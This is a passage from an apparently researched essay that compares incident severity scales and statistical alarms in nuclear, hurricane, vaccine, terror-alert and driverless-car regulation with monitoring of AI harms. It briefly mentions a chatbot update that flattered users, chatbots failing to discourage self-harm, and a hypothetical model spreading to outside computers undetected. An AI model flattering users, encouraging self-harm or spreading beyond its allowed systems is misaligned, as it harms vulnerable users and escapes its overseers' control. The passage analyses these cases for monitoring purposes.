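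Still, an official who sets an alert threshold at magnitude 7 knows in advance how often earthquakes will reach it, while INES levels come with no such rate. Smythe's data suggest a catastrophic nuclear accident every 12 to 15 years, about twice the rate found by counting level 7 accidents. But that estimate depends on four accidents in 60 years, and without Three Mile Island it would be about one every 20 years.

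### Hurricanes that were worse than their category

The Saffir-Simpson scale sorts hurricanes into five categories by their highest sustained wind speed. Category 1 begins at 74 miles per hour, category 3 at 111 and category 5 at 157. Herbert Saffir, an engineer, and Robert Simpson, then director of the US National Hurricane Center, developed it in the early 1970s. Wind speed is a reasonable guide to wind damage to buildings. But Edward Rappaport of the Hurricane Center found that water caused about 90% of the direct deaths from Atlantic hurricanes and tropical storms in the United States between 1963 and 2012. About half of all the direct deaths came from storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes ashore.

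The height of a surge depends on the storm's width, speed and direction and on the shape of the seabed, as well as on the wind. The category can therefore be badly wrong about it:

| Storm | Category at landfall | Highest surge |
|---|---|---|
| Camille, 1969 | 5 | About 7 metres |
| Charley, 2004 | 4 | About 2 metres |
| Katrina, 2005 | 3 | About 8.5 metres |
| Ike, 2008 | 2 | 5 to 6 metres |
| Sandy, 2012 | None, with winds equal to category 1 | Almost 3 metres in New York |

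Katrina had weakened from category 5 to category 3 by the time it reached land, but it was very wide and had already built up an enormous surge. Some people on the Mississippi coast reportedly stayed at home because they or their houses had survived Camille, a category 5 storm. Ike was only category 2, but its surge swept away most of the houses on parts of the Bolivar Peninsula in Texas.

A further problem with Sandy was that the warnings depended on the type of storm. Forecasters expected it to lose the structure of a hurricane before landfall, so they issued no hurricane warnings for New Jersey or New York. The change in classification did not reduce the storm surge, and the storm killed more than 70 people in the United States.

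The original scale listed an expected surge for each category, such as 6 to 8 feet (about 2 metres) for category 2. The Hurricane Center removed these figures in 2010, citing storms such as Katrina, Ike and Charley. After Sandy, the weather service changed its rules so that hurricane warnings could continue when a storm changed type. In 2017 it began issuing separate warnings for storm surge. Separate warnings work better than adjusting the categories, since no single number could have described both Charley and Ike.

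### The proposal for a category 6

In 2024, the climate scientists Michael Wehner and James Kossin proposed a category 6 for winds above 192 miles per hour. They argued that because category 5 has no upper limit, it increasingly understates the danger as the climate warms. Five storms would have qualified for category 6, all since 2013. The strongest was Patricia, off Mexico in 2015, with winds of 215 miles per hour. The force of wind on a wall rises with the square of its speed, so Patricia's winds pushed almost twice as hard as those of the weakest category 5 storm, at 157 miles per hour ((215/157)² ≈ 1.9).

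Michael Brennan, the director of the Hurricane Center, replied that category 5 already means catastrophic wind damage, and that forecasters were trying to draw attention to individual hazards such as surge and rain. Simpson had given a similar answer years before, saying that winds above the category 5 threshold would seriously damage a building however well it was designed.

Both sides have a point, because they have different uses in mind. Wehner and Kossin want to show how storms are changing, and a scale that stops at category 5 hides that change. A family deciding whether to leave home gains little from a category 6 if it should already leave for a category 5. The new category would not have helped people in the path of Ike or Sandy, and it might have made a category 2 storm sound milder.

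### The same faults in scales for AI

The highest level of the scale in the Delphi study of AI risks covers everything from a million deaths to the end of humanity, so the scale does not separate extinction from smaller disasters, which is the most serious distinction it could make. This does no harm if the highest level already triggers the strictest possible duty. But researchers deciding which risks to work on first lose important information, and an estimated number of deaths alongside the level would help them.

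*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* has the same fault as the hurricane scale, because its proposed bands count only deaths. An AI system that helped someone seize control of a government without killing anyone would be in the lowest band. California's law has a related weakness, because it defines frontier models by computing power, much as the hurricane scale rates storms by wind. It would not cover a smaller model that was unusually good at hacking. Adding more kinds of harm and taking the highest level helps, but it puts different kinds of harm at the same level, as at INES level 5. Publishing a separate rating for each kind of harm, as forecasters now do for wind and surge, avoids both problems.

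Ratings based on casualty counts also tend to be revised late. California's casualty threshold is easy to apply to a plane crash, but investigators might need months to count the victims of a fault in medical software. The first count is also likely to be too low, as it was for Hurricane Maria. If a developer learns that a model has spread to outside computers but can't tell how many, it could follow the precedent of Japan's tsunami warnings and first report that the incident may be very large and hasn't been measured yet. That would be safer than giving a more precise provisional number that is too low.

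The last fault is that the people who rate an event often have an interest in the result. Countries rate their own nuclear accidents, and in 2011 NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power in Japan. Wheatley and colleagues have similar doubts about the IAEA, which both promotes nuclear energy and helps to regulate it. Smythe goes further and calls the agency "essentially a trade association", which is unfair to a body that also inspects nuclear sites for signs of weapons work. OpenAI is in a similar position to NISA when it rates its own incidents. NISA did at least publish its estimates for iodine and caesium, so anyone with the manual could check the level. AI companies could likewise publish the facts behind each rating, such as how many outside systems a model entered and how long it went unnoticed.

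## Alarms that sound when harm exceeds its normal rate

Scales like INES and Saffir-Simpson grade one event at a time, so they don't help with harm made up of many small events. For that kind of harm, a regulator has to check whether the events are happening more often than usual. Gomez and colleagues suggested monitoring continuous AI harms this way. Factories and health agencies have used alarms based on this check for decades, and their records show how often the alarms go wrong.

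### Setting an alarm on a monthly count

Suppose that past records lead a regulator to expect 10 reports a month of a certain harm. The number will vary even if nothing has changed. If the events are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* reports:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Here λ is the expected count, 10, and *k*! means 1 × 2 × ... × *k*. The probabilities for 19 or more reports add up to 0.7%, so an alarm with a threshold of 19 would sound falsely about once every 12 years.

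The same alarm is slow to detect a real change. If the true rate rises by half, to 15 a month, the count reaches 19 in only 18% of months, so the regulator waits an average of five and a half months for the alarm. Even if the rate doubles, the alarm sounds in only 62% of months.

False alarms multiply when the regulator watches more than one kind of harm. With twenty such alarms, checked monthly, it should expect

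20 × 12 × 0.0072 ≈ 1.7 false alarms a year

Raising each threshold to 23 would cut this to about one every 14 years, but each alarm would then detect a 50% rise in only 3% of months. *Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety* (Black, Eskola and colleagues, 2009) gives a real example of running many tests at once, in which 55% of California's census tracts have at least one type of cancer that looks abnormally common by a test that should be wrong only 1% of the time. About 80 independent tests per tract would produce that result by chance (1 − 0.99^80 ≈ 55%).

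Real alarms will probably perform worse than these figures suggest, because reports are rarely independent. Black and colleagues warn that one report of harm on the first day of a vaccination campaign can prompt many similar reports over the next few days. A regulator can tolerate two or three false alarms a year if each only requires someone to read the reports, but not if each halts a product.

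### Longer windows, control charts and cumulative sums

The regulator could count over a longer period, because chance variation matters less when the numbers are larger. The thresholds here keep the probability of a false alarm at each check near 0.7%:

| Period | Expected count | Alarm at | False alarms a year from 20 alarms | Chance of detecting a 50% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 10 | 19 | 1.7 | 18% |
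| Three months | 30 | 45 | 0.5 | 52% |
| One year | 120 | 148 | 0.15 | 99% |

Counting harm over longer periods mainly reduces false alarms. It improves detection less than it first appears, because a monthly alarm gets three chances in a quarter. Its chance of sounding at least once is 45%, compared with 52% for the quarterly alarm. Longer periods also make short bursts of harm harder to detect. If the rate triples for one month and then returns to normal, the monthly alarm sounds 99% of the time, but the yearly alarm sounds only 26% of the time.

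Walter Shewhart, an engineer in the Bell telephone system, invented the control chart in the 1920s to spot faults in manufacturing. It plots each count against the average, with a limit three standard deviations above. For a monthly Poisson count that averages 10, the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2, so the limit is 19.5 and the alarm sounds at 20. Later users added rules for runs of high counts. Eight months in a row above 10 has a 0.1% chance of happening at the normal rate, but a 36% chance if the rate has risen by half. The chart also has a lower limit, and a count below it may mean people have stopped sending reports.

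The British statistician E. S. Page went further in 1954 with the cumulative sum, which carries each month's excess forward:

total = previous total + this month's count − 12

If the total falls below zero, it returns to zero, and the alarm sounds at 10 or more. The 12 subtracted each month lies between the normal rate of 10 and the raised rate of 15, so the total tends to shrink in normal times and grow after a rise. Suppose four months bring 14, 16, 13 and 17 reports. None reaches 19, but the total goes from 2 to 6 to 7 to 12, and the alarm sounds in the fourth month. With these settings, false alarms come about once in 13 years and a 50% rise takes about four months to detect. The simple monthly alarm gives more false alarms and takes longer to detect the same rise, but it doesn't require the regulator to decide in advance how large a rise it most wants to find.

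### Coincidences after vaccination

Vaccine safety is probably the closest precedent for watching a product with hundreds of millions of users. When a country vaccinates millions of people in a few weeks, some of them will fall ill or die soon afterwards whatever is in the vaccine. Black and colleagues published expected counts for several conditions in October 2009, as many countries prepared mass campaigns against H1N1 swine flu. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder of the nerves that can cause paralysis, the British rate was 1.87 cases per 100,000 people a year. Over six weeks, that gives

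10,000,000 × 1.87/100,000 × 42/365 ≈ 21.5 cases

They repeated the calculation for other conditions:

| Coincidental cases per 10 million people vaccinated | Within a day | Within a week | Within six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | 0.51 | 3.58 | 21.5 |
| Sudden death | 0.14 | 0.98 | 5.75 |
| Optic neuritis (women only) | 2.05 | 14.4 | 86.3 |

Guillain-Barré syndrome was the obvious worry because cases had risen during an American swine flu vaccination campaign in 1976. Black and colleagues predicted at least 200 coincidental cases in a vaccination campaign reaching 100 million Americans.

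In 2006, Israel interrupted its flu vaccination campaign after four people died within 24 hours of an injection. All four were at high risk because of their age and existing illnesses. People like them die at a rate of more than 1 in 1,000 a week, and later analysis suggested that about 20 deaths within a day would have been normal for the number vaccinated. But if 20 deaths were expected, the chance of four or fewer would be about 0.002%. Either other deaths went unreported, or 20 was too high an estimate because people who feel close to death don't go for a flu jab. A count below expectations is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the reporting is complete and the comparison group is right.

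The 2009 vaccine did cause some harm. cme30.eu's *Meta analysis finds small excess risk of paralysis disorder* summarises a study of 23 million vaccinated Americans, which found about 1.6 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome per million. At the British background rate, an alarm with less than a 1% chance of sounding falsely would have had a 9% chance of detecting that excess among one million people and a 74% chance among ten million. The researchers judged that the benefits of vaccination greatly outweighed the harm, a comparison that an alarm based on case counts can't make.

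### When the expected count is wrong

The calculation is simple, but the background rate is often hard to establish. Black and colleagues' figure for sudden deaths uses a British rate for people aged 16 to 64. An American military rate in the same paper is about ten times as high and would give about 50 deaths instead of six. When researchers checked the files behind Guillain-Barré diagnoses in American hospital data from 1992 to 1994, they confirmed 14% as definite cases and rejected 31%.

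*Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested how much such errors matter. Simple comparisons with a background rate missed fewer than 10% of real effects, but in some scenarios they raised a false alarm every time. Adjusting for age and sex, and taking background rates from people who had just visited a doctor, reduced false alarms to around 50%. A further statistical correction reduced them to the intended level but increased the number of missed effects. The 0.7% from the Poisson formula covers only errors due to chance, and errors in the expected count can be far larger.

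A large excess is much easier to trust. *RSV Vaccination Programme for Older Adults* compared the rates of 39 conditions in Scotland after vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, with their expected rates. Nine people went to hospital with Guillain-Barré syndrome within four weeks, while researchers had expected 0.74. The chance of nine or more cases by coincidence is about one in ten million, so no plausible error in the background rate could explain the excess. Optic neuritis also occurred at about 11 times its expected rate, but there were only two cases. The researchers required at least three cases before calling anything a signal, which is sensible when checking 39 conditions.

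Comparing two products can remove the need for a background rate. *Reports of Guillain-Barré Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination in the United States* (Abara, Gee and colleagues, 2023) covered 488 million doses. Reports of the syndrome exceeded the expected number for the Janssen vaccine but not for the Pfizer or Moderna vaccines. They were also 9 to 12 times as frequent after Janssen as after either other vaccine. The people who received each vaccine may have differed, but a general tendency to over-report would have affected all three.

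Serradell, Fretta and colleagues (2025), in *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, are more sceptical. European regulators had required makers of COVID-19 vaccines to run these comparisons, at first every month. They write that the comparisons found no new safety concerns. In one case, a regulator asked a company to include sepsis in its count of a rare inflammatory condition. Sepsis is at least 150 times as common, so the result was meaningless. The authors all work for vaccine companies, which would benefit from a lighter duty, and none were employed by Janssen or AstraZeneca, whose vaccines other researchers have linked to Guillain-Barré syndrome. Still, their advice is reasonable. They would reserve the method for testing suspicions that arise in other ways, such as from a doctor's account of a strange case.

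### The flu pandemic of 2009

An alarm can also go wrong by measuring the wrong thing. In 2009, WHO's six-phase scale for pandemic influenza defined phase 6 by spread alone. The same new virus had to cause sustained community outbreaks in at least two WHO regions. WHO declared phase 6 for the H1N1 virus on June 11, although most people who caught it recovered without medical care.

Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger and of quietly removing severity from its definition of a pandemic. Some suspected a financial motive, because declaring phase 6 would activate certain governments' advance contracts with vaccine makers. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of a committee of outside experts, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decision, and noted that WHO had delayed phase 6 until the spread was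 undeniable. None of WHO's guidelines since 1999 had made severity a requirement for a pandemic. However, a WHO web page had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and the committee thought WHO had invited suspicion by deleting those words on May 4, 2009, without explanation.

On the main charge, the committee argued that people should judge WHO by what it knew at the time. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. That is about 24 deaths, or 2.7% of the patients, many of them young. In August, advisers to the American president described a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. This turned out to be about five times too high, but countries had to order vaccine before anyone knew that.

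This defends the people who made the decision well, but the scale they used less well. Death rates among hospital patients are a poor guide to the severity of a virus that most people recover from at home, and WHO had no agreed way to turn such early figures into a level of severity. Its director-general called the pandemic "moderate", but nobody had defined the word. When WHO considered a severity index in 2008, the United States already had one with five levels based on the share of patients who die. WHO decided that conditions varied too much between countries for a single index to work.

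The design fault was that a threshold for spread triggered a duty whose value depended on severity. Spread is a good reason to share virus samples and start preparing a vaccine, but whether to buy tens of millions of doses depends on how many people the virus is likely to kill. The committee recommended keeping spread as the definition of a pandemic, cutting the number of phases (possibly to three), and measuring severity separately, with numerical definitions for words like "mild" and "severe". It also advised WHO to practise on ordinary flu seasons.

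### Grading a flu season against earlier ones

WHO took up that advice in 2017 with its pandemic influenza severity assessment, or PISA. According to WHO's *Frequently asked questions on PISA*, countries rate each season or pandemic on how easily the virus spreads, how serious the disease is, how much illness and death it causes, and how much it strains hospitals. They base each rating on how current figures compare with those of earlier years.

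A simplified version shows how the thresholds work. Suppose that hospital admissions for flu reach a typical peak of 4 per 100,000 people a week, and that peaks usually vary by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. More precisely, the logarithms of the peaks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of log(1.5). The agency can then choose thresholds that a given share of seasons will exceed:

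- Moderate, exceeded by half of seasons: 4
- High, exceeded by 10%: 4 × 1.5^1.28 ≈ 6.7
- Very high, exceeded by 2%: 4 × 1.5^2.05 ≈ 9.2

Each level therefore has a known frequency, unlike INES levels. But a short record makes that frequency less reliable. If the agency had estimated the typical peak and its variation from five seasons, the next ordinary season would have about a 7% chance of rating "very high" instead of 2%. Short records are common. For example, *Establishing Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment (PISA) parameters and thresholds for Canada's FluWatch* (2023) used five seasons.

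In *Establishing thresholds and parameters for pandemic influenza severity assessment, Australia*, Vette, Bareja and colleagues (2018) also based their thresholds on five years of data, from 2012 to 2016. They applied the thresholds to the 2017 season, which rated "high" for transmission, "extraordinary" for impact and "moderate" for the seriousness of the disease, except among people aged 65 or over, for whom seriousness was "high". A single number would have hidden these differences. The ratings matched those of Australia's national flu committee, but this is limited support for the thresholds because the committee had also judged the season partly by historical ranges.

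However, a relative scale doesn't show how much harm a usual year does. Even a season rated "low" kills thousands of Americans.

### The terror alert that never returned to normal

The United States introduced a colour-coded terror alert on March 12, 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. The levels were green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The alert began at yellow and never fell to blue or green before it ended in April 2011. The Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level* argues that constant warnings made the public stop listening.

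The whole country was at orange for only 93 days, according to the official dates, in five periods, the last of which ended in January 2004. The national level was yellow, or "elevated", for the other 97% of the time, so "elevated" was the normal state, and nobody had defined what it was elevated above. The official guidance, reproduced in NOAA's *Security Advisory*, assigns green to "a low risk of terrorist attacks" but gives no way to measure the risk. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), an audit for Congress, found that the Department of Homeland Security had not documented how it decided to raise or lower the level. Most federal agencies that answered the auditors' questions ran at high security whatever the colour, so an orange alert changed little for them.

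Without a written rule, officials had good reason not to lower the level, because they might lose their jobs if they lifted an alert just before an attack, while keeping it in place too long wasted money and attention. The department raised the level for flights to orange or red in August 2006 after British police uncovered a plot to bomb airliners. DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) shows flights still at orange more than four years later.

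A task force reviewed the system in 2009. Its members were evenly split on whether to keep a graded scale, but agreed that any new one needed criteria for changing the level, according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). One member of the council complained that New York and Washington had been in "a permanent orange". The task force also proposed making blue the new baseline. The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe* reports that the task force suggested ending any higher alert within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it.

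The time limit was the better of these two ideas. It works even when nobody can measure the normal level of threat, because officials must justify continuing an alert rather than ending it. The blue baseline would have made the scale reflect more accurately how officials used it, but it would also have meant never returning to green. In 2011 the department dropped the colours. Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*, a county's guide to the replacement, explains that each alert now has an expiry date, which the department can extend.

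### When one case is enough

Smallpox is not the only disease that countries must report to WHO after a single case. The International Health Regulations also list polio caused by wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. This may look like a different kind of rule from a Poisson alarm, but it is the same one with a very small expected count:

| Expected count | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Alarm level compared with the expected count |
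|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.0% | 100 times |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.5% | 20 times |
| 1 | 5 | 0.4% | 5 times |
| 10 | 19 | 0.7% | 1.9 times |
| 100 | 126 | 0.7% | 1.26 times |

When a type of event almost never happens, one case is strong evidence that something has changed. Detecting a change in a common event takes many more cases, but a smaller percentage increase is enough. Alarms triggered by a single case therefore suit types of AI event that have almost no base rate, even when the first one does little damage.

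For other events, a country asks whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. It must notify WHO if at least two answers are yes. The 2011 committee found this test more flexible and useful than the list of notifiable diseases it replaced. A study from Geneva found that the test flagged nearly all the events that should be notified, but also a fair number that shouldn't, as its designers had intended.

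A clear threshold doesn't guarantee a quick report. Countries must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event, but 40% of the national offices that answered a survey first needed clearance from two or three other people or departments. WHO often learned of outbreaks from unofficial sources and then asked the country to confirm them.

### How rising harm becomes normal

An event on a single-case list can become common. In April 2009, a single case of the new H1N1 virus was an event of international concern. By August 2010 the virus was behaving like seasonal flu, and WHO ended the emergency. This was reasonable, because the virus was there to stay and counting each case no longer served a purpose. But people continued to die from it, and those deaths are now part of the normal level that later seasons must exceed to count as severe.

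The same thing can happen with no decision at all if an alarm updates its own baseline. Suppose a regulator expects each month's count to equal the average of the previous twelve, and the harm grows by 1% a month from a starting rate of 10. After five years:

- the true rate is 10 × 1.01^60 ≈ 18 a month
- the average of the previous twelve months is about 17
- an alarm based on that average needs a count of about 29, and has a 1% chance of sounding in any month

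The rate has risen by more than 80%, yet the alarm sounds hardly more often than it would by chance. If the regulator had kept the original baseline of 10 and the threshold of 19, the alarm would now sound in nearly half of all months. An alarm with an updated baseline detects sudden jumps well but rarely detects slow growth. Slow growth may be the more likely pattern for AI, because its use spreads month by month.

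Choosing which years count as normal can have a similar effect. Biggerstaff, Kniss and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic Assessment of Multiple Routine and Near Real-Time Indicators*, left out the 2009 pandemic when they set American flu thresholds. CDC, the American public health agency, later left out the 2020–21 season, when there was hardly any flu. Including the pandemic would have raised the thresholds and made a future pandemic look milder, while including the quiet year would have lowered them and made ordinary seasons look worse. Both exclusions seem right and have obvious reasons that anyone can check, but a company would need a much better explanation for leaving out its own worst months.

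A fixed baseline also goes out of date. A regulator can adjust for growth in the number of users by measuring reported harm per user. A news story that prompts more people to report harm is harder to adjust for, but the regulator could track reports of a harm that the service can't plausibly cause, since the story would probably increase those reports too.

The safest arrangement is to run two alarms. One compares the latest count with the past year to detect sudden jumps. The other compares it with a fixed period, preferably from before the technology spread, to detect slow growth. The task force on terror alerts put the burden of proof on officials who wanted to keep an alert going. When only the second alarm sounds, the burden should instead fall on those who want to silence it by adopting a newer baseline.

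## AI harm spread thinly over many people

Alarms like these depend on an expected count, and for a popular chatbot that count can be enormous. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If they died by suicide at the world rate, the yearly number of deaths would be

800,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 72,000

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to the Chinese technology news report *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026). With that many users, the same calculation gives 108,000 deaths a year, or about one every five minutes, even if ChatGPT has no effect on anyone.

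The estimate is rough, since few young children use ChatGPT and OpenAI doesn't offer it in China. But no reasonable correction would bring it near zero, so a count of deaths among users can't be used to trigger a duty. A real effect could also be large but hard to detect. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 5%, it would add 5,400 deaths a year, and most would be hard to distinguish from the 108,000 expected anyway. This would be standing harm, which continues at a low rate across many people with no single event to point to.

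### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of distress in a given week:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
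| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The groups overlap because one person can show several signs. The last column assumes the shares have not changed since October 2025. Researchers still relied on these figures in 2026.

OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 0.05% of weekly users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that OpenAI's system flags 80% of them, along with 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag

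0.05% × 0.8 + 0.03% = 0.07%

of users, which matches OpenAI's estimate, yet three in seven of them would be false positives. If a revised system wrongly flagged 0.06% instead, the total would rise to 0.10% although users were no sicker than before. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with these, because its tools keep changing. Human reviewers can't settle the matter either. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

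None of these figures shows that ChatGPT made anybody ill, and surveys of the general population don't help much. In American government surveys, about 1.4% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them showed signs of it in only one week of the year, about 0.03% of adults would show signs in any given week, a fifth of OpenAI's figure. If each showed signs in six weeks of the year, the share would be 0.16%, slightly above OpenAI's figure. ChatGPT's users could therefore look much worse than other people or about the same, depending on how many weeks we assume.

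### Finding a comparison group

A fair comparison needs people who resemble ChatGPT's users but differ in their exposure to it. People who don't use chatbots are a poor choice because distress leads people to seek chatbots out. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study of adults who use generative AI. Nearly a third of them had turned to it for help with their mental health, as had almost half of those in severe distress.

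Patient records are also hard to interpret. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that at one large medical centre, 61% of "AI psychosis" cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis. Chatbots may have triggered illness in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or the figure may reflect age, since first episodes usually come in early adulthood, when people also use chatbots heavily. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how many of the centre's other psychosis patients were in a first episode, and how many of those used chatbots.

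The best comparisons are between people who received different versions of a chatbot for reasons unrelated to their health. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. Mostly the same people used ChatGPT before, during and after the update, so differences between users could not easily explain any rise in psychiatric emergencies during those days.

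OpenAI could also introduce a new safeguard for 200 million randomly chosen users one month earlier than for another 200 million. At the world rate, about 1,500 people in each group would die by suicide that month. If the safeguard prevented 10% of those deaths, the difference would have about an 80% chance of being statistically significant. OpenAI has enough users for such a study, but it rarely learns when one of them dies or goes to hospital. Matching accounts to medical records would provide this information but considerably reduce users' privacy, so a study of volunteers may have to come first.

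### Driverless cars, where companies count the miles

Regulators of driverless cars have most of the information that chatbot regulators lack. Operators record every mile, a US order requires them to report crashes, and police records provide a human crash rate for comparison.

The order comes from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, which loosened it in June 2025. A company must now report a crash within five days if its driving system was on within 30 seconds of the crash and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. For driverless cars, companies must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle needs towing, and must report other crashes with more than $1,000 of damage monthly.

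A crash can count under the order no matter who caused it. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a row of stopped vehicles in San Francisco and killed one person. That crash counted because one of the stopped vehicles was an empty taxi from Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent. A 30-second limit is much easier to apply than a test of causation, and investigators can work out the blame later.

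Waymo's researchers compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. Human drivers would have had about 13 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, and Waymo had 2, a reduction of 85% (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). Crashes with any reported injury were about 80% less frequent. In an update covering 96 million miles, up to June 2025, the reduction in serious crashes was 91%.

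Waymo has an interest in these results, although it publishes the data behind them. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury rate. Without that correction, the 80% reduction would be about 70%, which is still large. The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car would want Waymo compared with similar drivers and cars.

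An average can also hide a fault that every car shares. In late 2025, a school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The cars hit no children, so the fault did not show up in the crash rate, but Waymo recalled its software.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that records of this length are too short to compare deaths. The arithmetic supports him. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles, and a record without any would prove little. If a fleet has no deaths, it needs enough miles for human drivers to have caused three, because the chance of seeing none would then be only 5% (e^(−3)). Each death in the fleet raises the requirement:

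| Deaths in the driverless fleet | Miles needed for 95% confidence that it is safer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |

If a self-driving fleet were 20% safer than human drivers, it would need to drive about 4.5 billion miles to have even a 50% chance of showing this from deaths alone. Serious crashes are about twenty times as common as deaths, so counting them would show a difference much sooner. Chatbot regulators could similarly look for changes in emergency visits for self-harm, which are far more common than suicides.

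### Separating harm from exposure

For most AI systems, nobody publishes a measure of use comparable to miles driven for cars. In an ICML workshop paper, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to work with partial data. They point out that the number of recorded incidents can rise because people report more of them, because more people use the system, or because each use does more harm.

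Their method starts with a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods, and divides one by the other to get harm per exposure. The two trends together give one of four labels:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
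| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence is too weak to establish either trend, the answer is "unclassifiable". Analysts should decline to give an estimate if the range experts consider plausible spans more than a factor of 100.

The paper's main example covers conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as a harm if the chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it.

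| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Exposure rose and harm per exposure fell, so Mengesha and colleagues apply the label "mitigating". Allowing for uncertainty, they give that label a weight of 59%, against 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating". A plain count from the AI Incident Database would have been far more alarming, rising from 2 cases in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because two entries described broad patterns instead of individual cases.

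However, the estimates of harm are probably much too high. The paper assumes that about 60% of replies were harmful until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These shares closely follow OpenAI's results on test conversations it chose for their difficulty, and OpenAI says those error rates don't represent ordinary use. The paper also applies ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot. The downward trend is more believable than the totals, but it still depends on OpenAI's account of how much its own product has improved.

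Comparing whole years also hides what happened within them. The paper estimates that chatbots had 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025, and assumes that 0.15% of them had such a conversation each week. Its own inputs therefore give:

- January 2024: 34 million × 0.15% × 60% ≈ 31,000 harmful conversations a week
- December 2025: 243 million × 0.15% × 8% ≈ 29,000 harmful conversations a week

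On these numbers, total harm had fallen back to its starting level, although seven times as many people were using chatbots. The yearly comparison, however, shows a 70% rise. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period. It also fails for most deliberate harm, including cyberattacks and deepfake scams, which they could not classify because attackers don't disclose how many attempts they make.

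### Finding patterns in individual reports

Sometimes a regulator has a stream of complaints but no good estimate of total harm or total use. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), Jessica Dai and colleagues show that regulators can still use such reports to determine whether the system harms some groups more than others.

Besides the reports, the method requires only each group's share of users. Suppose that teenagers are 5% of a chatbot's users but send 20% of the reports, which is four times the average rate. If harmed teenagers are twice as likely as other harmed users to send a report, the true difference in harm is closer to a factor of two. The method therefore depends on an assumption about how much groups differ in their willingness to report.

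Reports arrive one at a time, and a regulator who runs an ordinary test after each one will eventually get a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which allow for constant checking. One kind of sequential test works like a bet. The regulator starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 4 (20%/5%) for each report from a teenager, and multiplies it by 0.842 (80%/95%) for each report from anyone else. If teenagers really send only 5% of reports, the score has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. Suppose that 5 of the first 25 reports come from teenagers:

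4⁵ × 0.842²⁰ ≈ 33

After only 25 reports, the score has passed 20, so the test flags teenagers. A regulator watching 20 groups would have to raise the threshold to 400 to keep the same overall risk of a false alarm.

Dai and colleagues tried their method on data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions. It identified groups already known to suffer more harm, from a fraction of the data researchers had originally used. This is encouraging, but finding a known pattern is easier than recognising a new one. The method also can't detect harm that affects every group equally, however severe.

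### The Arcadia Impact study

A regulator that finds a pattern still has to decide whether it is serious enough to act on. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, give the full version of the escalation scheme discussed earlier. They developed it in a research programme run by the non-profit Arcadia Impact, to decide when an AI incident needs an international response. It asks eight questions in order:

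1. Was AI a causal factor?
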